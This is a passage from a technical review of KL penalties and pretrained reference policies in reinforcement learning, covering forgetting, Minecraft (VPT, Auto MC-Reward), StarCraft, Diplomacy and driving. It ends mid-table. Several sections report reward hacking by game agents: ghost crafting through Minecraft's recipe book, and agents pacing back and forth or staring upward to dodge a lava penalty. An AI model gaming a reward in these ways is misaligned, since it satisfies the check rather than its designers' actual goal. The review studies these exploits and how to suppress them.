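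The researchers also varied how many new subtasks the robot faced before reaching the ones it already knew. They measured how much faster it learned than a robot trained from scratch, on a scale where 0 means no faster and 1 is the maximum. With one new subtask, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 on pushing around the wall and replay cloning scored 0.93. With four, the scores were 0.00 and 0.97.

When the familiar subtasks came first, plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods or slightly better. In this task, at least, the retention methods helped only when the familiar subtasks came later. The previous section showed that the penalty also limits overly large early updates. If that had been the main benefit here, the retention methods should have helped in either order.

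### Why the methods worked in different places

Kickstarting did best in NetHack but failed so completely in the other two tasks that Wołczyk and colleagues left it out of those charts. Imitation helped in NetHack because the pretrained policy was a decent player in CLOSE, the first level. Many of the skills needed there, such as fighting and finding food, are also useful deeper in the dungeon, and the penalty still applied as the agent descended. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, the pretrained policy had never seen CLOSE, so imitating it there was as useless as in the earlier drawer example.

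Even in NetHack, kickstarting struggled to maintain the agent's skill at Sokoban, a puzzle the agent doesn't encounter early in training. Replay cloning drew on about 8,000 AutoAscend games that included the puzzle, so the agent rehearsed the solution throughout.

Kickstarting's lead over replay cloning could be partly due to a difference in how the penalties were weighted. The researchers reduced the weight of the kickstarting penalty at every training step, halving it about every 35,000 steps, but kept the replay penalty constant. A retention penalty also holds back improvement wherever the pretrained policy is mediocre, so the kickstarted agent had more freedom to improve on its teacher as its penalty shrank.

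EWC provides different evidence about the cause. Its penalty is

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta^*_i - \theta_i)^2,$$

where θ*ᵢ is a weight in the pretrained network, θᵢ is the same weight now, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old policy's action probabilities respond to changes in that weight. The agent pays nothing for an unusual action as such. It pays for changing weights that its old behavior relied on. EWC nevertheless raised the NetHack score from 647 to 3,976 and kept success in Room 7 steady. This supports the view that plain fine-tuning fails largely because it overwrites shared weights, and that the benefit doesn't depend on imitating the pretrained policy in each new state.

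Replay cloning and EWC are also mathematically related. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, start from the forward KL on old-task data, which is zero when the weights haven't changed. Zero is its minimum, so its slope there is zero too, and the first term that matters for small changes is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

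where F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of these sensitivities for every pair of weights. Keeping only its diagonal gives a penalty of the same form as EWC's, though Luo and colleagues average over the old policy's own outputs, which the original EWC does not. EWC is thus roughly a local approximation to replay cloning that needs no stored data during fine-tuning. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further, and it ignores how weights act in combination. Either could explain why EWC helped in all three tasks but never matched replay cloning.

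### Forgetting in large language and robot models

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters. Since 2025, several teams have found that reinforcement learning causes surprisingly little forgetting in such models, sometimes even without a penalty.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, on picking up a can. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which they ran with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while leaving older abilities nearly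 unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning made similar gains only by sacrificing older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which the model learns only from outputs it has just produced. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6, and gives one correct answer with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1. Keeping only the correct outputs and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The reverse KL from the original model is then ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on a dataset containing only the rarer correct answer would give the same accuracy but a reverse KL of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training ends at the fully successful policy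 closest to where it started. In this setting, on-policy training itself helps keep the model close to its original policy, as the penalty does.

To test whether KL explains forgetting, they trained a small network on two image tasks, then fine-tuned it on one while measuring its accuracy on the other. Forward KL on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and reverse KL explained 93 percent. The change in weights explained 58 percent, even when weighted by Fisher information, as in EWC. In the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent. They also built supervised labels for the small network that kept KL as low as possible, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The link between KL and forgetting therefore doesn't just reflect which algorithm they used, though they say they have no mechanistic explanation for it and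 haven't tested it at the largest scales.

*Retaining by Doing* also found that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but its evidence for the role of KL is weaker. It compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.05, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the penalty barely changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Even there, forgetting was much milder than under supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on other tasks fell by 3.4 points with GRPO and 27.8 with supervised fine-tuning. The paper also found that KL from the original model did not always track forgetting. Supervised training forgot much less when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which again suggests that on-policy data matters more than the penalty.

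Luo and colleagues dispute that reinforcement learning generally resists forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used tasks that were too narrow, or old datasets that models might already have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO and no penalty, average accuracy fell from 59.3 percent right after each task to 48.5 percent at the end of training. With a KL penalty measured on the current task, it fell from 58.7 to 52.2 percent.

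They conclude that the current-task penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. For this model the penalty did reduce the loss, from about 11 points to 6.5, but they found no consistent gain in final accuracy across the three model sizes they tested. Their explanation resembles the one for kickstarting and Sokoban: a penalty on current-task data can't detect a change in behavior on older tasks unless the two kinds of data are similar. They also prove that the reward lost on an old task is at most

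$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and the last factor is the average forward KL per token on the old task. With B = 1, H = 100 and an average KL of 0.0002, the old task can lose at most 0.1 in expected reward. The KL on the new task gives no such guarantee.

The paper's own method protects the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. With it, performance fell by only 2.4 points, from 69.7 to 67.3 percent. The derivation leads to a squared penalty like EWC's, but training with a squared penalty on the protected weights ended at only 57.4 percent, barely above the 55.9 percent reached with no protection. The successful version penalized the absolute size of each change, which keeps most protected weights almost still. The theory therefore helps explain which behavior to protect,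 but it doesn't fully account for why this method worked.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, reported more optimistic results with robot models. They trained a large pretrained model on series of simulated manipulation tasks using GRPO and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Without any method designed to retain skills, forgetting averaged 1 percentage point or less on all three sets of tasks, and success on tasks outside the training series rose by 3 to 6 points. Adding EWC did not clearly improve retention, and it slowed learning. On one set, average success ended at 66 percent with EWC and 81 percent without it. But GRPO's standard form includes a KL term, so these results are weaker evidence about training without a penalty than Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, which explicitly left it out.

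On-policy training alone can't explain these good results, because the NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge agents also learned from their own recent play and still forgot badly without a retention method. Those agents were much smaller networks and had to master one part of a game before they could practice the next, while a language model can receive any question at any time. Hu and colleagues likewise found that forgetting increased significantly when they removed the large pretrained model, LoRA or on-policy learning.

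## What the Minecraft experiments tested

Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrated forgetting by testing old skills at intervals during training. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues instead inferred it only from the items their agent obtained, which were also the items it was rewarded for. Their experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the penalty helps an agent learn, but almost no evidence about exploits. According to a more recent account of the project, one of its agents learned to exploit the reward.

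### The diamond pickaxe task

Baker and colleagues gave the agent 10 minutes, or 12,000 frames, to obtain a diamond pickaxe from scratch in a new world. The agent first has to collect logs and turn them into planks, sticks and a crafting table. A wooden pickaxe then lets it mine stone, and a stone pickaxe lets it mine iron ore. It smelts the ore into ingots in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, which it needs to mine diamonds. Skilled players usually take more than 20 minutes to do this.

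The agent would almost never have earned a reward given only for the final item, so the team rewarded every item along the way. They gave each kind of item 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on its tier, then divided those points by the number of that item a player would need. One log was worth 1/8 of a point and one diamond 8/3.

| Tier | Items that earn reward | Most the tier can pay |
|---|---|---|
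| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestones, and one each of crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamond | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes, without limit | 16 for three diamonds and one pickaxe |

Training ran for about 1.4 million episodes. An agent with random initial weights scored almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the foundation model, the policy cloned from the full set of videos, scored about 13 points. The best agent scored about 25 points. It started from the early-game model, which was the foundation model trained further on videos of players' first minutes in a new world.

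This agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57, 15 and 12 percent.

Both successful agents trained with the penalty, but the weaker one, which started from the foundation model, never learned to smelt iron. It got as far as obtaining iron ore and furnaces. Smelting iron was the researchers' own example of a latent skill worth protecting. The researchers think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt even when it had all the materials. The penalty can help keep a skill about as likely as pretraining made it, but in this case that likelihood was too low to be useful.

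### The run without the penalty

For the ablation, Baker and colleagues started from the early-game model again and set the penalty to zero. Progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which are together worth at most 4 points. These are the same four items that the early-game model could obtain before reinforcement learning. The researchers attributed this to the agent forgetting later skills, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe.

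This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments couldn't show the loss because the early-game model didn't make wooden pickaxes to begin with.

The unpenalized agent needed a much lower learning rate, which complicates the comparison. The team tuned that rate, which makes the comparison generous to this agent, but the result still mixes the benefit of retaining skills with the benefit of steadier training. A lower learning rate would explain slower progress, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the agent stopped improving with more than 90 percent of its training left.

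Lack of exploration is harder to rule out, because the penalty also replaced the entropy bonus. The training settings include an entropy bonus only for the agent with random initial weights, so the ablated agent apparently had neither the bonus nor the penalty. It may have kept some ability to make a pickaxe but stopped trying anything beyond what already earned reward. A run with an entropy bonus and no penalty would have helped distinguish this from forgetting.

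Each result also comes from a single training run, because a run took about six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs. Even so, the difference between 25 points and at most 4 is too large to attribute confidently to chance, so the penalty, or something it stood in for, clearly mattered.

### A penalty that fades

Baker and colleagues found that a high penalty coefficient kept the agent from properly optimizing the reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started high and multiplied the coefficient by 0.9995 after each training iteration. Over roughly 4,000 iterations this gives

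$$\beta_{4000} = 0.2 \times 0.9995^{4000} \approx 0.027.$$

The coefficient halves about every 1,390 iterations, falling to about 0.074 midway through training and to about a seventh of its starting value by the end. The stated aim is to protect skills early on while guaranteeing that the agent can eventually maximize the reward, "regardless of how different its behavior has to be" from that of the pretrained policy.

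Weakening the penalty over time suits skill retention, since the reward can maintain skills once the agent is using them. It is less suited to skills the agent needs only near the end, because these must survive longest and the penalty is weakest by the time the agent needs them. But a penalty that stayed strong would also have kept the agent close to the pretrained policy, which could barely make a crafting table.

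The same guarantee makes exploits harder to suppress, because the penalty fades while a flaw in the reward remains. In the earlier three-action example, an exploit needed a reward advantage of about 2β to make up half of the agent's choices. This schedule cuts that threshold by a factor of 7.4 during training, and further training would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. An exploit whose extra reward did not outweigh the penalty in the first week could outweigh it in the second, even if the game and the reward stayed the same.

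### What the item counts leave out

The team judged its agents by total reward and by how often they obtained each item. Both measures come from the reward the agents trained on. This matters little for the diamond pickaxe, because obtaining one was the goal. It matters more for the other items, which were rewarded because they were supposed to help agents reach that goal.

Baker and colleagues rewarded the agent for torches because they improve visibility and keep enemies from appearing, and for coal partly because it can fuel a furnace. But the agent rarely placed its torches or smelted with coal. It was rewarded for having these items, so it had no direct reason to use them. This gap between the reward and its purpose is harmless, but the penalty did not close it.

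Human players found diamonds in 15 percent of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12 percent, so those who found diamonds usually went on to make it. The agent did so only about one time in eight. It may have run out of time, found fewer than the three diamonds it needed, or never properly learned the last step. It may also have learned to keep mining instead, since every further diamond earned another 8/3 points. The published counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

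When the researchers guarded against bad incentives, they mostly did so through the reward. They capped the number of each early item that could earn points, and divided each item's points by its cap so that the agent wouldn't make planks at the expense of a crafting table. Without the caps, each log and the four planks it makes would earn 0.325 points, so an agent could match the best agent's 25 points without leaving the forest, by chopping about 77 logs. At three seconds per log, the chopping would take less than four minutes, not counting walking and crafting.

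A cap removes this incentive throughout training, regardless of the penalty's coefficient or how far the policy has moved. But it works only for exploits that the designers foresee. They left diamonds and diamond pickaxes uncapped to encourage the agent to continue after its first pickaxe.

Some bad behavior doesn't affect the reward. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a VPT agent that sometimes attacked villagers standing under tree leaves, and suggests that it relied on misleading visual cues. The paper then tests the agent in specially built situations, in one of which it killed a villager. This looks like a mistake in recognizing objects, not an exploit, but a chart of items obtained wouldn't show it either way.

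### Ghost crafting

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published four years after the original paper, collects stories of AI systems surprising their developers. One of them describes an actual exploit from the VPT project. Jeff Clune worked on both papers.

The exploit uses Minecraft's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the crafting grid, the item appears in the inventory anyway. The player can't use the item and hasn't spent any resources, and the game doesn't register it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. An agent fine-tuned from the foundation model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, so it had no real table on which to make a wooden pickaxe.

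Dharna and colleagues don't say how often this behavior occurred or identify the training run. Their account is also hard to reconcile with the published results. They describe an agent that failed to learn the skills it needed to get a pickaxe, but the published agent that started from the foundation model mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. They may be describing a different run or an early stage of the published one.

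If the exploit appeared in the published run, the agent learned it with the KL penalty on, at its standard settings. That would not be very surprising, because the pretrained policy probably gives a reasonable probability to both clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory, which are ordinary things for a player to do. The penalty applies to each action separately, with no extra penalty for combining them. It was also a forward KL penalty, which is weaker against exploits than reverse KL.

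Dharna and colleagues report that ghost crafting did not occur when training started from the early-game model. They suggest that this model had a stronger tendency to craft items properly because it had trained on videos in which players do so constantly. On this account, a better pretrained policy prevented the exploit. The penalty may have helped preserve the policy's tendency to craft properly, but it was apparently not enough by itself.

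Ghost crafting is an unusual exploit because it earns less reward than playing properly. An agent with a fake crafting table gets one point and loses access to nearly everything that follows. Dharna and colleagues argue that an agent that has learned to reach the later items will therefore abandon the exploit if it rediscovers it. Retaining skills helps suppress an exploit like this, because an agent that can still craft properly can earn more by doing so. In CoastRunners, going in circles scored higher than racing, so the agent had no such reason to stop.

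Ghost crafting could also explain the ablation result. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent collected the reward for crafting tables but never made a wooden pickaxe, which is what ghost crafting would produce. Forgetting remains the more likely explanation because their ablation started from the early-game model, where the exploit reportedly didn't occur. But the item counts would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require checking whether the crafting tables were real.

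### An earlier test in the MineRL competition

Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020) presented better evidence of forgetting two years before VPT, in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*. They entered a competition to train an agent to collect a diamond within 15 minutes of play, using human demonstrations and only 8 million frames of practice. Their cloned policy could sometimes complete later steps, so they could measure whether reinforcement learning made the policy worse at those steps.

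Plain fine-tuning cut the average score from 16.2 to 2.9. The agent completed early steps more often than before and later steps much less often. Because the reward roughly doubled from step to step, the losses on later steps outweighed the gains on early ones. Scheller and colleagues attributed the drop to practice on the early steps overwriting skills for the later ones, the same explanation Wołczyk and colleagues later gave.

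Reusing stored experience and giving the value function its own network brought the score back to 15.7, roughly where it had started. Adding CLEAR, a method that penalizes the KL divergence between the agent's current action probabilities and those it had when it collected the stored experience, raised the score to 37.5, and the agent reached the later steps more often. The scores are averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes.

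CLEAR also holds the agent's reward predictions near their past values, so the gain isn't due to the KL term alone. The team also raised the score from 15.7 to 27.1 without a KL term or any other penalty, by ignoring every update that would make an action less likely. Adding this method to CLEAR gave 39.9, which was not clearly better than CLEAR alone. Human demonstrations averaged 1,004, far above even the best agent's score.

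CLEAR and VPT use different reference policies. In VPT, Baker and colleagues compared the agent with a frozen pretrained policy throughout training. Scheller and colleagues, who used CLEAR, compared their agent with its own earlier versions, drawn from a store in which new experience replaces old. This discourages sudden change, but the reference can drift. If the agent slowly picked up an exploit, the exploit would enter the store, and the penalty would begin to preserve it along with the agent's other behavior. This matters only if the goal is to suppress exploits, which was not Scheller and colleagues' goal. They measured success by the task reward itself, so their results don't show whether their agent learned an exploit this way.

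### Exploits with the penalty on

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed exploits and trained with a KL penalty in every experiment. They copied the penalty from VPT, with a coefficient of 0.125, to prevent forgetting and "overly aggressive policy update". They gave digging horizontal tunnels as an example of a skill worth keeping. Unlike the VPT team, they also kept an entropy bonus.

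The Minecraft experiments tested a method of reward design in which the language model GPT-4 writes a reward function as code and the agent trains on it. GPT-4 then reads records of the agent's failed attempts and revises the code. The agent starts from a policy that imitates a scripted Minecraft player, and in one task it has to find diamonds underground without dying in lava.

The first reward function rewarded the agent for moving. The agent learned to go back and forth, so GPT-4 rewrote the code to reward visiting new places. A later version penalized having lava in view, to keep the agent from walking into it. The agent learned to look straight up or down, which kept the lava out of view but also kept it from searching for diamonds. GPT-4 then added a constraint on the viewing angle, and the agent learned to turn left or right and keep going.

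The penalty evidently didn't prevent these exploits. Like ghost crafting, they consist of actions that are common in ordinary play, such as stepping back or tilting the view. They are exploits because the agent repeats them or does them at the wrong time.

Li, Yang and colleagues also measured how often the agent found diamonds, which shows how each reward affected performance on the actual task.

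| Training | Found diamonds (%) | Died (%) | Escaped lava (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 102.2 |
| Reward for success only | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4's reward, no review or revision | 35.1 | 58.2 | 30.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4's reward, reviewed and revised | 45.2 | 45.2 | 70.0 | 142.8 |

Training on the unrevised reward left the agent worse than the policy it started from on every measure. Success fell slightly, and lava escapes fell considerably. This happened with the penalty on, as one would expect with a flawed proxy. The improvement came from fixing the reward.

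The second row also fits poorly with the retention account. When the only reward was for success, the agent often ended up looking upward, unable to dig its way out, and success fell from 38.9 to 0.5 percent. It had lost the tunneling ability that the penalty was supposed to preserve. The penalty coefficient may have been too low, or the entropy bonus may have pushed the agent away from its pretrained behavior. The ablations removed parts of the reward-writing system but kept the penalty, so they can't show why the agent lost this ability or whether the exploits would have been worse without the penalty.

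### Minecraft agents since 2025

Many newer Minecraft agents are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce actions as text. Their developers tend to use GRPO, an algorithm from language-model training, and often treat the KL penalty as a routine setting. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a coefficient of 0.01 for both of its reinforcement learning stages, although the second used about ten times as much data as the first. *World2Minecraft* (2026) also used 0.01, "to regularize the policy", when fine-tuning a model on Minecraft prompts and answers. That phrase could refer to retaining skills or to suppressing exploits.

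*KPHarness* (2026) trained its agent with "no additional KL reward penalty". That wording rules out a penalty in the reward but not in the loss, where GRPO normally puts it. The agent first learned to imitate about 765,000 recorded action sequences, then trained for 400 steps of GRPO on 32 tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. The learning rate was 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the lowest peak rate in the cross-level agent's reinforcement learning, so the policy may have had little opportunity to move far. An agent can't collect extra completion reward by piling up planks, but the reward still depends on a check that an agent might fool, as happened with the recipe book.

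*Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) included an ablation of the penalty in Minecraft. It used a world model, which predicts what the screen will show after a given action but doesn't play the game. With a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty helped the smallest version, with 300 million parameters, and hurt the versions with 700 million and 1.2 billion. A fixed coefficient can evidently suit one model and not another of the same design, but the result doesn't directly apply to agents that choose actions.

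DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to collect diamonds without a pretrained policy or any human data, so it had no human behavior to stay close to. It used an easier method of breaking blocks than the VPT agents did. The paper reports that a KL objective contributed a great deal to the agent's success, but that objective trains the world model and does not involve imitating players.

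Its successor, Dreamer 4, brought the penalty back but reversed the direction of the KL divergence. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, cloned a policy from human play, froze a copy, and trained the original by reinforcement learning entirely inside a world model. They penalized divergence from the frozen copy using reverse KL with a coefficient of 0.3. The algorithm they adapted had used forward KL, and they switched to better constrain the policy to "the space of reasonable behaviors". That purpose is much closer to exploit suppression than to skill retention.

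That constraint made sense because both the simulated game and the reward came from learned models. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that items in the simulated inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, so an agent could in principle learn to produce screens on which it appears to own a diamond. Retaining old skills was less of a concern because the team froze the main network and updated only small output layers, leaving most of the weights behind those skills unchanged.

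The experiments also measured performance separately from the training reward. After training in the simulation, the agent played 1,000 episodes of real Minecraft, each lasting 60 minutes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent. It did better than the cloned policy it started from, especially on the harder items, so training on the learned reward improved real play despite any flaws in that reward. But the paper compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with cloned agents, and didn't test reverse KL against forward KL or no penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed.

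## Reasons for the penalty in StarCraft, Diplomacy, driving and robotics

Outside Minecraft, researchers have given two further reasons for keeping an agent close to a human policy. In StarCraft, they wanted the agent to keep exploring a wide range of strategies, which is similar to skill retention. In Diplomacy and driving, they wanted it to act compatibly with people. This second reason is harder to classify, because an agent that ignores human conventions may be exploiting a reward that leaves them out, or may never have encountered people in training.

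### StarCraft: keeping many strategies in play

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A match takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaStar, the first agent to reach the game's highest league.

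A StarCraft policy that has learned to fight with ground units illustrates the exploration problem. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units before it can learn to use aircraft well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that a good air strategy needs, but records of human games already contain such strategies.

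AlphaStar's developers used human data in three ways. They trained the initial policy to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they added a KL loss toward a frozen copy of that policy. They also gave some agents extra reward for following the build order and choice of units from a randomly selected human game, which they call a strategy statistic. They said they did this "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity", and to make the agent robust against likely human play. The paper's main description doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence. The developers kept the entropy bonus alongside the penalty, whereas in VPT the penalty replaced it.

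An ablation added the uses of human data one at a time:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy statistics | 1,540 |

These runs used one map and one of the possible match-ups among the game's three races. On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot is rated 418, so the agent without human data played very poorly.

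Reinforcement learning without the penalty improved on imitation by only 84 Elo points. Adding the penalty gained another 380, more than twice as much as the strategy statistics did. This is good evidence that the penalty helped the agent learn to win, but weaker evidence that it prevented forgetting, because the unpenalized agent still ended up above its starting point, whereas plain fine-tuning in NetHack cut the agent's score to about an eighth. AlphaStar may have lost some strategies while improving at others, but one overall rating can't show that. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, but they used this measure to compare ways of choosing opponents and reported only Elo for the KL ablation.

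The ablation doesn't test robustness against people either, because the opponents were other AlphaStar agents, including some that followed particular human strategies. People played AlphaStar online, where the final version was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players, but they faced either the imitation policy or the complete system, so those games don't isolate the penalty's effect.

### Why winning leaves little to exploit

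The basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues didn't discount later wins, so that the reward would reflect the goal of winning. If the designers want an agent that wins, a bizarre strategy that beats strong opponents achieves their aim. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat could collect points without racing.

The word "exploit" also has a different meaning in this work, where it refers to using a weakness in an opponent rather than in the reward. AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents that included exploiter agents, which were trained to find strategies that beat the main agents. Finding such strategies is part of playing well, unlike finding weaknesses in the reward, and a reward for winning has few weaknesses.

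The developers wanted AlphaStar to win without inhuman advantages, but its interface gave it a few. It could select units anywhere and target places outside the camera view more accurately than people can. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the agent "does not seem to exploit these extra capabilities" because of the human prior, meaning what it learned from human games. This is the closest the StarCraft work comes to claiming exploit suppression. Their evidence is a statement from Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the team, who found the agent's play fair and not superhuman. They don't compare how agents with and without the penalty used the interface, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

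A hard limit of 22 distinct actions in any five seconds restricted the agent's speed. Like the caps on rewarded items in VPT, this limit works regardless of the penalty's strength. Loosening it made the agent weaker, possibly because the agent then put more effort into fine control of its units and less into learning varied strategies.

Two later StarCraft projects copied the penalty. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) added a KL loss "to prevent RL policy deviating from humans", but their main experiments include no run without it. Their agent beat two top professionals, each by two games to none. Against one, it massed landed Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Human players seldom used this strategy, but some have since adopted it. The penalty evidently allowed unusual behavior that earned enough reward. This is useful when the reward is for winning, but it would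 also let an agent exploit a flawed reward.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Their training loss, like AlphaStar's, penalizes the agent for leaving its imitation policy, so this penalty apparently doesn't guarantee variety. They blamed insufficient exploration. As part of their solution, they fine-tuned separate imitation policies on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, then trained a specialist from each one with a larger penalty for leaving it. The penalty can preserve only what its reference policy does, so using more reference policies gave them more variety.

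Han and colleagues also added a KL penalty toward the agent's own previous version, saved about every 12 hours. They turned it on for the last 15 of 57 days, and the agent improved faster. The penalty resembles CLEAR in the MineRL competition, where the reference moved with the agent. A penalty of this kind can steady training, but it doesn't hold the agent to a fixed model of human play.

### Diplomacy: playing well among people

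Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and need one another's support to advance. In the no-press version, they can't exchange messages and have to infer intentions from moves. An agent that learns chess by playing itself can in principle reach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The same training doesn't guarantee this in Diplomacy, because a strategy that works among copies of the agent may fail among people with different expectations.

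Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted agents that were both strong and humanlike. They applied the penalty while the agent was choosing a move, not while training a network. On each turn, the agent samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitation policy. A value network trained on human games estimates how each combination would turn out. The search then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy π to increase

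$$u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho),$$

where u is the estimated value given the other players' policies, ρ is the imitation policy and β is the strength of the penalty. This is reverse KL. After many rounds, each player's policy approaches the same exponential form as the best policy under reverse KL in training, with an action's average estimated value in place of its reward.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well the search predicted moves in 226 human games and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At β = 0.1, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With a mild penalty of β = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than unpenalized search and predicted moves about 6 percent more accurately.

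A likely reason is that the search applies the penalty to every player, so it models the others as playing somewhat like people. When the opponents do imitate people, this improves the agent's predictions of their moves as well as restraining its own. The advantage was small in a more varied pool of eight agents, where the penalized agent averaged 32.9 percent of the score and the best unpenalized search averaged 31.3 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

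Limiting the search to 30 likely human actions was not enough to make it humanlike. Unpenalized search chose from the same kind of list but predicted human actions less accurately, because it did not account for which of those actions people preferred. Jacob and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the imitation policy eventually stays below D/β, where D is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 10 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. That is too loose to ensure humanlike play, so the prediction tests are much better evidence of it.

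In chess and Go, the researchers used a standard search method that is approximately equivalent to a forward-KL penalty. With a moderate penalty, accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for the strongest chess model and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent in Go. With the weakest penalty, it fell to 52.4 percent in chess and 57.1 percent in Go. With some settings, the search predicted human moves better than the imitation policy and won more than 90 percent of games against it. The researchers found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one. However, they were comparing strength and similarity to human play, and none of their games had a deliberately flawed reward, so the results don't show that forward and reverse KL penalties suppress exploits equally well.

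The game score doesn't measure how well an agent predicts human moves. Such accuracy is part of the true reward if the designer wants a humanlike partner, but irrelevant if the designer only wants to win. Playing with people is a more direct test. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the penalized search to self-play training and entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both versions had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. Agents trained this way can therefore do well among people, but the tournament compared complete agents, so it can't establish how much of their success came from the penalty.

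### Driving: a reward that leaves things out

Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow human conventions rather than a solution it worked out with copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested this idea in simulated traffic built from recordings of real roads. A car earned 1 point for coming within 2 meters of its destination before a short scene ended. The simulator removed cars that crashed or left the road. The researchers gave no reward for keeping a safe distance or following traffic rules because they wanted the cars to learn those habits through imitation.

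They trained one policy to drive all the cars, with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here ρ is a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving, and λ was 0.06 in the main results. This has the same form as kickstarting, although the paper also writes the penalty as part of the expected reward.

To approximate driving among people, they had the agent control one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. On 10,000 scenes outside the training set, the results were:

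| Policy | Other cars | Reached goal (%) | Left road (%) | Collided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Recorded people | 44.0 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
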